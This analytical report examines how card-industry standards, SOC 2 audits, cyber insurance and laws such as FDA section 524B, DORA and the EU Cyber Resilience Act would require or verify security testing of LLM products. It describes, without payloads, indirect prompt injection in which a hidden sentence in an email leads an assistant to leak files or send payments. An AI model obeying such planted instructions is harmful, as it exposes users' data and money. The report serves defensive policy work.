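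The House committee found that Hannaford Brothers, a grocery chain, learned on 27 February 2008 that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. The chain received its certificate the next day.

Attackers breached Target, the American retailer, in 2013. Its chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel, later said the company had received its certification that September, about two months before the attackers began copying card numbers from its tills. They had entered with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor, so the attack again began well outside the payment systems.

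Clarke told the 2009 hearing that the standard should require more frequent penetration tests, and that only continuous test attacks and prompt repairs would reduce breaches. The 2024 version still sets the basic interval at 12 months. More testing might have found the flaw in Heartland's web form, but Carr focused more on encrypting card data along its whole route, so that an intruder would find less to steal. Clarke made a similar case for chip cards, citing British figures that showed losses on card transactions fell by 67% in the three years after the switch to chips began, although criminals then used copied British cards in countries without chip cards. Both measures limit the damage from a successful attack, as David C recommends for prompt injection.

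### What a SOC 2 report contains

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC 2 in 2011, partly because buyers had been treating an older kind of audit report, meant for checking financial accounts, as proof of security. In a SOC 2 engagement, the supplier describes its system and its controls, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on them. Every report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the correct processing of data.

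SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly three months to a year. Suppose the maker of the email assistant lists a yearly penetration test among its controls. For a Type 1 report, the auditor would check that the company had made suitable arrangements for the test. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would also look for evidence that the test took place on time, such as the tester's report, and perhaps for records of the repairs. The auditor doesn't attack the assistant for either type of report.

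The supplier does not have to list a penetration test. The AICPA's criteria call for a company to evaluate whether its controls are working, and mention penetration tests, internal audits and outside certifications as ways to do so. Security Arsenal's *PCI DSS penetration testing requirements (Requirement 11.4)* contrasts this with the card standard, which explicitly requires a penetration test.

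Penetration tests became customary anyway, probably because they suit everyone involved. An auditor who needs evidence of an evaluation can readily accept a dated report from an outside firm, and the supplier can send the same report to customers who ask about testing. But because SOC 2 doesn't prescribe the test, it also doesn't specify how independent the tester must be, what the test must cover or how much work it must involve. A supplier could meet its own stated control with a two-day test of its website that didn't cover the AI assistant.

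### Weak reports and the Delve allegations

The supplier chooses and pays the auditor, but the supplier's customers rely on the report. Suppliers increasingly buy software that collects evidence for the audit, and some of the software vendors have business arrangements with audit firms. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* cites an April 2026 article in the *Journal of Accountancy* that named undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats to auditors' independence in such arrangements.

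In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused one of these vendors, Delve, of faking the process. The startup had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, and promised certificates in days where others took months. The accuser, writing as deepdelver (2026) in *Delve*, alleged that the company produced fake evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that audit firms then approved them without real checks. The accuser also alleged that Delve skipped major requirements and then told clients they were fully compliant.

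Delve denied this, saying that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) noted that, if the accusations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real controls or testing, and that liability may fall on the companies that relied on them.

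Although the allegations don't establish how common fabrication is, they show that a buyer may be unable to tell a report with invented evidence from one with real evidence. Even Delve's defence gives a buyer limited reassurance, because it relies entirely on auditors the buyer didn't choose. Workplace Privacy Report, a law firm's blog, treated the affair as a lesson for companies that use SOC 2 reports to vet suppliers, however the dispute ends.

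Weak SOC 2 reports are probably a bigger problem than fraudulent ones. Coalfire's *Fraudulent GRC Allegations* argues that a cheap report may contain nothing false and still rest on templates and very little work by the auditor. Coalfire has a commercial interest in this view because it sells more thorough assessments, but the point also follows from suppliers' incentives. A customer who asks only whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report gives that supplier no reason to pay for a careful one.

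### Why these documents spread, and who sets their scope

The card standard spread because the buyers' side was concentrated in five card networks, which agreed on one set of rules for merchants. Cheney counts more than seven million American merchants that accept cards, and none of them could choose a network with laxer rules.

SOC 2 had no such central authority. Buyers coordinated loosely by asking for the same thing, and suppliers had good reason to comply. Under the card standard, for example, a supplier to merchants can either prove its compliance with one assessment and a short attestation or undergo a separate assessment by each customer's assessor. Almost any supplier with several hundred customers will prefer the single assessment. A buyer can request proof in one line of an email and check it in a minute if it reads only the first page.

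This arrangement is convenient, but it limits the evidence buyers see. The Council expects suppliers to share the attestation but accepts that they may treat the full report as sensitive. The requirement is also weaker further down the supply chain. A merchant must list its suppliers, get their written acceptance of responsibility for card data and check their compliance status every year. But it can keep a supplier that doesn't comply, unless that supplier performs some of the merchant's own duties under the standard.

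The supplier also helps decide what the document covers. Under the card standard, a company can shrink the cardholder data environment by separating it from the rest of its network, which is called segmentation. Without adequate separation, the whole network is in scope. The Council recommends segmentation because it lowers the cost of the assessment and leaves card data in fewer places, so a narrow scope can reflect a real security improvement. To check that the separation works, the standard requires penetration tests of the boundary every 12 months for merchants and every six months for service providers. A tester could check the limits on an AI agent's tools in the same way.

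SOC 2 has no comparable rule. The supplier sets the boundary of the audit in its description of its system, which can cover servers and staff accounts but omit an assistant the company launched last month. The description may also leave out the AI company that supplies the underlying model. Buyers can find these omissions by reading the description, but the auditor's opinion at the front of the report may still be favourable.

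The two schemes differ most after something goes wrong. Visa could publish Heartland's removal from the list, penalise its banks and require it to hire an approved investigator. No single customer has that power over a SOC 2 supplier, and most customers would never learn that a listed penetration test had missed the product they use. AIUC-1, whose certificate was linked to SOC 2 in 2026, and the questionnaires that companies now send to AI suppliers depend on the same loose coordination among buyers. They can quickly make it customary to ask for a document, but each buyer still has to check that the tester attacked the right product.

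## Cyber insurance and multi-factor authentication

An insurer has more reason than a customer to care whether a company's answers about its security are true, because the insurer may have to pay for a breach. A customer who accepts a weak SOC 2 report may never find out that it was weak. American officials once had high hopes for this incentive, and in October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security invited experts to Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the reasoning was that insurers would learn from claims which protections worked, then reward policyholders for adopting them, as fire insurers do with sprinklers.

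### How insurers set prices before the ransomware losses

Cyber insurance began as cover for lawsuits over stolen personal data. A 2002 California law required companies to tell people when their data had leaked. Many of those people sued, and insurers offered to pay the legal costs. Policies later covered other losses, including those from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money to release them.

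*Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, examines how insurers priced these policies, using documents they filed with state regulators between 2007 and 2017. The documents included 44 security questionnaires and 96 rate schedules. Some insurers charged every small business the same price. One of them expected a computer attack to hit 0.20% of policyholders and cost $49,800 on average, for an expected loss of $99.60 per policy. It added its margin and charged $153.

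Other insurers started with a base premium that depended on the customer's size. In one schedule, it rose from $5,000 for companies with up to $100 million in assets to $45,000 for those with up to $100 billion. Insurers could then adjust the premium for the customer's industry, for example by multiplying it by 0.85 for a construction firm or 1.20 for a healthcare provider.

The most detailed schedules also used answers about security. A California insurer asked whether the applicant had a written security policy and whether it reviewed that policy every year. It multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90 if both answers were yes, and by 1.10 to 1.20 if both were no. A company could therefore pay 18% to 33% less than one that answered no to both questions. The process clause for the email assistant also required only a written policy and an annual review.

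The insurers had little evidence for these numbers. One told regulators that it had set its rates by analysing those of its main competitors, which Romanosky and colleagues interpret as relying on someone else's guess.

### The demand for a second proof of identity

An insurer's loss ratio is the claims it pays divided by the premiums it collects. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the usual target as 40% to 60%. American cyber insurers had a ratio of 32.4% in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack alone caused about $3 billion in insured losses that year. With about two-thirds of premiums left after claims, they had little financial reason to question applicants closely.

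Ransomware attacks became more frequent and more costly from 2019, according to *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a report by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. Insurers' loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many policyholders. Some organisations could hardly get cover.

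Insurers also began to insist on particular security measures. Marsh McLennan identified 12 that a company needed to avoid being refused cover, including tested backups, prompt software updates and staff training. One of the most prominent was multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in. The insurer At-Bay told large, high-risk companies that it could typically offer them full ransomware cover if they had MFA.

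Insurers chose these measures largely by judgement. *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (Seymour and Woods, 2024) quotes an underwriter who said his firm had overhauled its approach to ransomware after the 2020 losses, but that "it was from my understanding and not from real data".

The questions about MFA became more specific over time. Travelers, a large American insurer, said in Insurance Times that it had stopped asking only whether a company had MFA and now asked whether MFA protected email and administrators' accounts. Marsh McLennan's questionnaire has separate questions about MFA for remote logins, administrators' accounts and the most sensitive data. A company that has MFA on its email but not on its servers could have answered yes to the general question, but would have to answer no to some of the specific ones.

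### Travelers v. International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois with 150 employees, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in early 2022. It disclosed that attackers had used an administrator's username and password to break into its systems in December 2020, and said it had improved its security since. Its president signed a form attesting that the company used MFA. The policy, worth $1 million according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), took effect on 4 April.

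In May ransomware hit ICS again. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used MFA to protect only its firewall, not the server or anything else. On 6 July Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy from the start (rescission). Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) described the suit as possibly one of the first of its kind.

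The case ended within two months. On 26 August both sides asked the court to declare the policy void from its inception, with no cover for "any person or entity" for past, present or future claims (Insurance Journal, 2022). ICS therefore lost its cover for every kind of cyber loss, including any claims by other people harmed by the attack. Because ICS agreed to this, no court decided whether its answers were false or how carefully a company has to read such a form.

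Under American law, an insurer can often rescind a policy over a false answer on the application, even if the mistake was honest. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application*, a broker's commentary, explains that the main question is whether the insurer would have accepted the customer if it had known the truth. The insurer doesn't have to show that the missing protection would have stopped the attack.

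This gives companies a strong reason to answer carefully but a weaker one to improve their security, because the penalty comes only after a large loss and only if the insurer finds the error. The insurer had not checked the server before it sold the policy, and it has less reason to pay for such checks if it can cancel later.

### Whether security improved

Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers with American insurance claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security measure, it calculated

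P(incident | "no") / P(incident | "yes")

A ratio of 2 means that companies without the measure were twice as likely to report an incident as companies with it. The table gives some of the results.

| What the company said it did | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Automatically enforced secure settings on its systems | 5.58 |
| Aimed to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 |
| Tested staff with fake phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 |
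| Required MFA for all remote logins | 1.25 |
| Required MFA for all administrator access | 0.85 |
| Required MFA for its most sensitive data or systems | 0.84 |
| All three uses of MFA | 1.44 |

Two of the ratios for MFA are below 1, so companies with those protections had incidents slightly more often. This is probably because companies that attracted more attacks were also more likely to have adopted MFA, not because MFA caused incidents. Only companies that used MFA in all three places had a clearly lower incident rate than those without it, by about 30%.

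The top result, 5.58 for enforcing secure settings automatically, is also less reliable than it looks. Because 96% of companies said they did this, the figure depends on the few that said no, and those may have neglected many other security measures. Marsh McLennan looked at each measure separately, so it couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the others.

MFA works far better in studies of individual accounts. Seymour and Woods cite research in which it reduced takeovers of accounts with leaked passwords by 98.56%. One likely reason for the difference is that an attacker needs only one unprotected way in, such as an old server not connected to the new login system. Marsh McLennan's Scott Stransky gave another reason in Cybersecurity Dive, which is that many companies put MFA on some systems so that they can "rightfully say they have MFA". Those companies can give insurers the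 answer they want without gaining much of the security.

Later evidence is also mixed. In a 2025 follow-up, Marsh McLennan linked phishing-resistant MFA, which a fake login page can't easily defeat, to a 9% lower likelihood of a breach, according to TechIntelPro. Insurers have begun to scan customers' systems from the internet, so they no longer rely only on what applicants tell them. The insurer Coalition, where Seymour works, found that businesses that exposed a common remote-control service to the internet were 2.5 times as likely to make a claim. Coalition sells such monitoring, but several other insurers and security firms have also found that scans help predict claims.

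These studies show only correlations. Seymour and Woods note that none uses modern methods for separating cause from effect, and that insurers distort the data by refusing customers with a known weakness. None of the studies compared companies whose insurers demanded MFA with similar companies whose insurers didn't. Insurers were clearly at least part of the reason more companies adopted MFA, but nobody has measured how many attacks this prevented.

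A recovery in insurers' finances wouldn't prove that security had improved either. If an insurer doubles its premiums and pays the same claims, its loss ratio halves.

### Schwarcz and Wolff's case for rules made in advance

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, think that insurers largely failed to do what officials had hoped for in 2012. Insurers didn't know how often attacks happened, because companies had to report little apart from leaks of personal data. The data insurers did collect went out of date as attackers changed their methods. Insurers often couldn't tell which protections a customer had in place when it was attacked. The lawyers they hired to manage incidents sometimes kept the findings from being recorded or shared, for fear that someone would use them in court.

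Insurers also lacked a good way to judge each customer's security. They relied on long questionnaires, which show whether a company uses MFA but not whether it left some old accounts unprotected. Most insurers therefore set premiums mainly by revenue and industry. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, companies learn from this that better security won't save them money.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to go the same way as cyber insurance. AI incidents are often invisible to outsiders, the technology changes quickly, and few insurers employ people who can examine it. Experts also agree on little about how to secure AI systems beyond broad ideas such as audits and red teaming. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules made in advance are likely to change much about how companies test and protect their models, and that governments should start by requiring incident reports, audits and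 tests.

Schwarcz and Wolff's account of pricing is broadly right but a little too simple. Romanosky and colleagues found that some insurers did adjust premiums based on applicants' answers to security questions, although the adjustments rested on weak evidence. More importantly, Schwarcz and Wolff give little weight to insurers' ability to refuse cover. After 2019, a company without MFA risked being refused, which was probably a stronger incentive to adopt it than a discount.

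They also concede that regulators would face many of the same problems in deciding what to require. If a law required companies to say whether they used MFA but nobody checked, regulators would get the same unreliable answers. The best argument for starting with a law is that a government can make every company report its incidents, which no single insurer can do. Congress passed such a law for cyber attacks on critical infrastructure in 2022, two decades after California's law on data leaks.

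### Trout's reply

Cristian Trout argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that insurers can reduce harm under the right conditions. He is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up behind the AIUC-1 certificate, and the company gains if people accept his argument. He discloses this, and says that he finished the research before he joined and that AIUC did not fund it.

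Insurance normally makes people less careful because somebody else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurers can more than offset this when their customers already had too little reason to be careful. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every house that is protected, so it has more reason to pay for fireproofing.

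His best example is nuclear power. American nuclear operators share a specialist insurer that employs engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for riskier ones. A 1981 analysis of its premiums implied that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor years, while a government study had estimated once in 20,000. The later accident record was much closer to the insurers' estimate. He also cites American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts, and who became 30% safer.

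He also thinks that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers continuously and agree on a few basic requirements, including MFA. He argues that even crude prices do some good, because premiums that rise with the size of a company's operations discourage it from expanding a risky activity too quickly, although they don't reward it for doing the activity more safely.

Trout is optimistic about insurance, but his theory supports it less strongly for ordinary AI products. He finds insurers most useful for rare catastrophes and less useful for small product failures, where customers already put some pressure on suppliers. He also finds that insurers struggle more with crime and give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million. A typical supplier of an email assistant would probably buy much less cover than that, and its main worry about prompt injection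 would be criminals.

He therefore favours making a few leading AI developers buy cover of $2 billion or more for specified catastrophes, preferably from an insurer they jointly own. He expects little from requiring many companies to buy smaller policies, which is closer to what would apply to the email assistant.

### Where they disagree

Schwarcz and Wolff see the losses of 2020 and 2021 as proof that insurers didn't understand the risk, while Trout blames the pandemic, which hardly anyone had foreseen and which sent staff home to work on poorly protected systems. He adds that premiums and loss ratios have since returned to earlier levels. The pandemic probably made the losses worse, but Marsh McLennan dates the rise in ransomware to 2019, before the pandemic began. Trout's claim that insurers now price the market as a whole well enough to make money is better supported. He accepts that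 this is little evidence of whether they can tell a safe customer from a risky one. FDD's *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation of the Cyber Insurance* (2025), a memo from a Washington think tank, goes further and describes insurers as still unable to price risk accurately.

Trout thinks AI insurers needn't wait for losses, because they can attack a live system cheaply and see what happens. This is an advantage over insuring nuclear power. But an insurer sets a premium from the number of losses it expects and their size. It can use a red-team test to estimate how often an attempt succeeds, but not how many criminals will try or what a leaked file will cost. Trout also expects AI losses to involve fewer adversaries than cyber losses do. That may be true of AI in general, but it can't be true of prompt injection, where every case involves an attacker.

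They also disagree about how much it costs to check a customer. Trout's view fits a standard automated test, while Schwarcz and Wolff's fits an attack designed for one product, which takes far more work. Cyber insurers reduced their costs partly by working with cloud companies, which already hold much of the information insurers need. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) counts these partnerships among the new products of the last decade. A cloud company can see whether a customer has switched on MFA, but its records wouldn't show whether a hidden sentence in an email can misdirect an AI assistant.

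Schwarcz and Wolff are closer to Trout on competition than the debate suggests. They report that brokers and clients press insurers to keep their checks light, and that an insurer that refuses may lose business to one that agrees. Trout accepts that competition can discourage effort, because if one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price the next year and take the benefit. He thinks insurers have more power to set conditions when cover is scarce, as it was when they demanded MFA. An insurer trying to break into the new market for AI cover is in a much weaker position to insist on an expensive test.

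The remaining dispute is about who bears the loss. An insurer has a reason to prevent harm only if it would have to pay for it, and it can avoid paying by excluding a risk or capping its cover. A liability insurer also saves money if the victim can't prove the policyholder was at fault. Both sides know of cyber insurers whose lawyers kept investigators' findings from the companies that needed them. Trout proposes making companies disclose more and making AI developers liable for catastrophes without proof of fault. For example, if a stranger's email makes an AI assistant leak a user's tax documents and the law doesn't hold the supplier responsible, the supplier's liability insurer has little reason to ask for a security test.

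Schwarcz and Wolff add that many products depend on the same few models, so one new attack could produce claims from many policyholders at once. An insurer would then have good reason to limit its cover even if each customer had tested its own product well.

### Why MFA was easy to demand

MFA addressed a known cause of losses, since attackers often logged in with stolen passwords, as happened at ICS in 2020. Companies could buy it ready-made. Insurers could also ask factual questions about it, because a particular login either requires a second proof of identity or doesn't. They could improve on the poor question "Do you have MFA?" by asking about each kind of login separately. After a loss, an investigator could check the answers.

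An insurer could require a prompt-injection test almost as easily as multi-factor authentication. It could ask whether an independent tester has attacked the product with indirect prompt injection in the past 12 months, and the supplier could answer yes or no. Suppliers can buy such a test, and an investigator can check the date on the report. But the answer only establishes whether a test took place, so a supplier whose product failed badly could still truthfully answer yes.

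"Does the product resist prompt injection?" has no accurate yes-or-no answer. Asking separately about emails, attachments and web pages would help the insurer find gaps, but each answer would still be a rate that depends on the attacker, as it did for Claude Opus 5. If a supplier's application gave its rate against a weak attacker and described the test conditions, the supplier would have answered truthfully, and its insurer would find it hard to cancel the policy the way Travelers did. By simply answering yes, the supplier would seriously risk losing its cover.

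Limits on what the assistant can do are much more like MFA. An insurer could ask whether the software blocks outgoing mail while a stranger's text is in the prompt, or whether a person has to approve every payment. The answers are facts that a tester can check before the insurer sells the policy and an investigator can check again after a loss. Trout suggests that insurers could require certain protections against prompt injection before they offer cover, and the research he cites is about securing the system by design rather than testing the model.

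Such a condition could also be evaded in the same way as an MFA requirement. A supplier could restrict outgoing mail, leave the assistant free to share files through a link, and still say that it limits what the assistant can do. The insurer would have to ask about every tool that can send data out or move money, and check at least some of the answers before selling the policy.

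## Medical devices, banks and connected products, where law requires security tests

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests of AI systems in advance, because they doubt that insurers will do so effectively. Three laws already require some of this for ordinary software. They cover connected medical devices in the United States, and financial firms and connected products in the European Union. Legislators passed the laws on medical devices and financial firms in December 2022, the year the term "prompt injection" appeared, so these laws are a good test of how far a general security duty covers an attack it doesn't name.

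### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before a company may sell them, so it can ask about security when the company has the strongest reason to answer. Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to companies that seek permission to sell a "cyber device". *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, in the U.S. Code, defines this as a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts a device with a USB port as able to connect to the internet, even if the maker never meant anyone to connect it.

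The company must submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, and a list of its software components. It must also maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security, and supply patches, urgently if a flaw is critical. The section doesn't mention security tests, but it lets the government decide what information an application must contain, and the FDA explains in guidance what it expects.

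The FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (3 February 2026), recommends that makers submit a penetration-test report that gives the testers' expertise and independence, the scope and length of the test, the methods and the findings. If an outside firm did the testing, the maker should submit the firm's original report. The maker should also provide its own assessment of the findings and justify any decision to leave one unfixed or fix it later. For later fixes, it should say when the update will be released and how long it will take to reach devices in use.

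An FDA reviewer can see how long the testers worked and what they tested. If they spent two days on a website and never touched the device, the reviewer can ask why. A customer who receives a SOC 2 report rarely gets this much detail.

The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and a company may propose another way to satisfy the law. But a maker without a penetration test would have to persuade a reviewer who can keep the device off the market. The statute requires a process, and the guidance recommends a test. The FDA's testing recommendations set no maximum attack success rate, and the reviewer judges case by case whether the result is good enough.

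*It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023) reported that the FDA would add section 524B to its "refuse to accept" checklist from 1 October 2023. An application that fails this check doesn't get a full review. Blue Goat Cyber, a security vendor, says in its *FDA Cybersecurity Guidance Summary 2026* that missing information required by the statute can still put an application on hold at the first screening, while reviewers usually raise other gaps later. Breaking the section's security requirements is also a prohibited act under the same law, as MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Submission Deficiencies* notes. But the main penalty is delay, which costs a company money even if no regulator takes it to court.

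Suppose a maker of bedside monitors adds an LLM assistant that reads patients' notes and can change alarm settings. The FDA's list of recommended tests includes misuse and unexpected inputs, but doesn't name prompt injection. The FDA also asks for evidence that the protections work against the threats the maker has identified. If the maker left out the threat of someone planting an instruction to the assistant in a patient's notes, a reviewer could reasonably ask why.

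The FDA also explains that a maker may leave an ordinary defect alone because it seldom occurs, but may have to fix the same defect if an attacker could exploit it. The monitor's maker may therefore have to fix an injection vulnerability even if the attack works only once in 200 attempts.

The rules on updates suit an LLM less well. Section 524B applies to a modified device only if the change requires a new application. The FDA gives examples of changes that are unlikely to affect security, including a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. The monitor's maker could describe a switch to a new language model this way and submit much less documentation. Yet Anthropic's September tests showed how much an injection's chance of success can depend on the model. The FDA recommends testing devices at regular intervals after release, for example every year,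 and these tests would eventually catch a more vulnerable model.

### Banks and other financial firms in the EU

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, stock exchanges and many other financial firms. All but the smallest firms must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The testers can be employees but must be independent. The firm must fix every problem the tests reveal and confirm that it has "fully addressed" each weakness.

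DORA gives firms a wide choice of tests, with examples ranging from penetration tests and source-code reviews to questionnaires. Firms must take changing risks into account, so a bank whose AI agent reads customers' emails and starts payments would struggle to justify not testing for prompt injection. The bank could still choose a weak test, and because prompt injection has no complete fix, it would find it hard to say when it had fully addressed the problem.

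DORA has a stricter rule for central securities depositories and central counterparties, two kinds of institution at the centre of the financial system. They must check for vulnerabilities before they deploy or redeploy any application that supports a critical or important function. If the check covered prompt injection, such a rule would probably catch changes to an AI agent's model or tools that a yearly test would miss.

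Financial regulators also require some firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, a more demanding exercise in which testers imitate the methods of real attackers. Regulators choose the firms by their importance to the financial system and their technological risk. Each firm must be tested at least every three years, though its regulator can change the interval. The firm proposes which critical functions to include, and the regulator must approve the scope. The testers then attack the live systems that customers and staff use.

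Testing an AI agent in a live system lets testers examine the real combination of model, tools and permissions, and the model is less likely to treat the situation as artificial. But a successful prompt injection could send a real payment. DORA requires firms to control such risks during the test and to use testers who carry professional indemnity insurance.

The largest banks must use outside testers every time. Other firms may use their own staff, with the regulator's approval, but must bring in outsiders for every third test. If a firm is tested every three years, outsiders might test it only once in nine years.

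Many of these systems belong to suppliers. If a test could harm a supplier's other customers, the supplier and the bank can agree on a pooled test, in which one tester examines the service for several financial firms. DORA also requires banks to include a duty to cooperate with threat-led tests in their suppliers' contracts for critical services. This is one source of the demands banks now make of AI suppliers.

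After a threat-led test, the bank gives its regulator a summary of the findings, a plan for repairs and proof that it followed the rules. The regulator then issues an attestation that the test met the requirements, which lets regulators in other EU countries accept the test without repeating it. A bank that failed badly would still receive an attestation, because it doesn't cover how well the bank withstood the attack.

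The member states set the penalties. Regulators must at least be able to order a firm to stop a practice, impose financial measures on it and name it publicly. They can also penalise individual managers where national law holds them responsible.

If an AI agent supports a critical function, threat-led testing is probably the most realistic test that any of the three laws requires. Criminals are already developing tools for indirect injection, so testers who imitate real attackers should increasingly try it. But at the pace at which Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1, a bank would go through about 15 models in the three years between tests.

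### The Cyber Resilience Act's duties and dates

Section 524B and DORA each apply to one industry. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", which include most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The law came into force on 10 December 2024, but most of its duties start on 11 December 2027.

From then on, Annex I (as reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu) will require manufacturers to "apply effective and regular tests and reviews" of their products' security and to remedy vulnerabilities without delay, in proportion to the risk. These duties last for the product's support period, which must be at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

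The European Commission published its final guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a manufacturer must regularly check whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for different tests, not just repeat the same ones at fixed intervals, and should test riskier products more often. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to rely on it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

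For most products, the manufacturer itself will carry out the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing before sale that a product meets the law. Stricter procedures apply to products that the Act classes as "important" or "critical" based on their core function. Important products include web browsers and general-purpose voice assistants for the home. A browser with a built-in AI agent, like the one OpenAI sells, would therefore probably count as important, while an ordinary email assistant probably would not.

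Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, makers of some important products can still assess their own compliance if they follow a harmonised standard. This is a European technical standard, and products that meet it are presumed to comply once the EU's Official Journal cites it. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) reported that the journal had not yet cited any standard for the Act. Without one, more manufacturers will need an outside body to assess their products. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's guide *EU Cyber Resilience Act* advises them to book early because these bodies have limited capacity.

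National market surveillance authorities will enforce the Act. They can investigate products already on sale, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But no outsider has to look at the tests for a self-assessed product before it goes on sale, so in that respect the Act gives buyers less assurance than the FDA's review does.

The reporting duties took effect first, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to give a first warning and 72 hours to follow it with more detail. Its final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix becomes available. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duties cover products sold before December 2027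 and continue after the manufacturer stops supporting them.

This duty does not cover flaws that researchers find and nobody exploits. Microsoft, for example, would probably not have had to report EchoLeak under it, since the company said the flaw had harmed no customers.

### Which LLM products the Act covers

Whether the Act covers software depends mainly on where it runs. Addleshaw Goddard summarises the Commission's view that software counts as a product if the user obtains it and runs it on their own equipment, as with phone apps and browser extensions. A web application used only through a browser is outside the Act, unless it supports a covered product.

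Cloud processing is covered as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed it or had it designed under its responsibility. The table applies these rules to some typical LLM products.

| LLM product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant installed as an app or browser extension | Yes | It runs on the user's side |
| The same assistant, available only on a website | Usually not | It runs on the supplier's computers |
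| Coding agent installed on a developer's computer | Yes | It runs on the user's side |
| Smart speaker with a model run by its manufacturer | Yes, including the model | The speaker needs the model to answer |
| Another company's general-purpose model, used by an app over the internet | The app is, the model service probably not | The app's manufacturer didn't design the model |

The same hidden sentence in an email can misdirect both versions of the assistant in the first two rows, but this law requires testing only for the installed version. A supplier could avoid that requirement by selling only the web version. Medium-sized and larger providers of such online services in the EU have security duties under a separate directive, NIS2, which regulates the company and its systems rather than the individual product.

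The last row probably describes many email assistants, since few suppliers train their own models. Even if another company runs the model, the app's manufacturer has to assess the risks to its own product, including those from outside services. If an attacker successfully exploits a component's flaw in the manufacturer's product, the manufacturer has to report it. It must also tell whoever maintains the component, unless they already know.

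If an update or other change alters a product's intended purpose or creates risks that the original assessment didn't foresee, the law treats the result as a new product, which needs a new conformity assessment. Addleshaw Goddard's examples are updates that materially alter data flows or add new external connections. Connecting the email assistant to a payment system would very likely qualify. If another company made the connection and sold the result, that company would take on the manufacturer's duties. Because the rule depends on the effects of a change, it avoids the weakness of a contract clause that requires a test only "before each major release".

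Replacing the language model is harder to classify. If the product's purpose and connections stay the same, the manufacturer can argue that the risk hasn't changed. The results for the Claude models suggest that it should run the tests before making that argument. Even when an update doesn't create a new product, the manufacturer has to keep its risk assessment up to date.

### Does a general duty to test include prompt injection?

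The case for including prompt injection in required security tests is strong, particularly under the Cyber Resilience Act. Legislators wanted the requirements to be "technology-neutral", so a supplier isn't exempt because its product fails in an unfamiliar way. Manufacturers must adjust their tests to new threats, and cyber security agencies have publicly warned about prompt injection. By December 2027, a supplier that had never tried it on an assistant that reads mail from strangers would struggle to argue that its tests were effective.

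It is much less clear how good the test has to be. A supplier could run a public list of old attacks, add a few new ones every year and claim that it had kept up with the threat. Nasr and colleagues' results show how little this can prove. The word "effective" gives an authority grounds to object, but the authority would have to argue this case by case until a standard or a court decision defines an effective test of an LLM product.

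The Act also appears to require a result as well as testing, because under Annex I products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment. Read literally, this requirement could keep almost every AI agent that handles outside text off the market, because its supplier knows that some prompt injection will eventually work.

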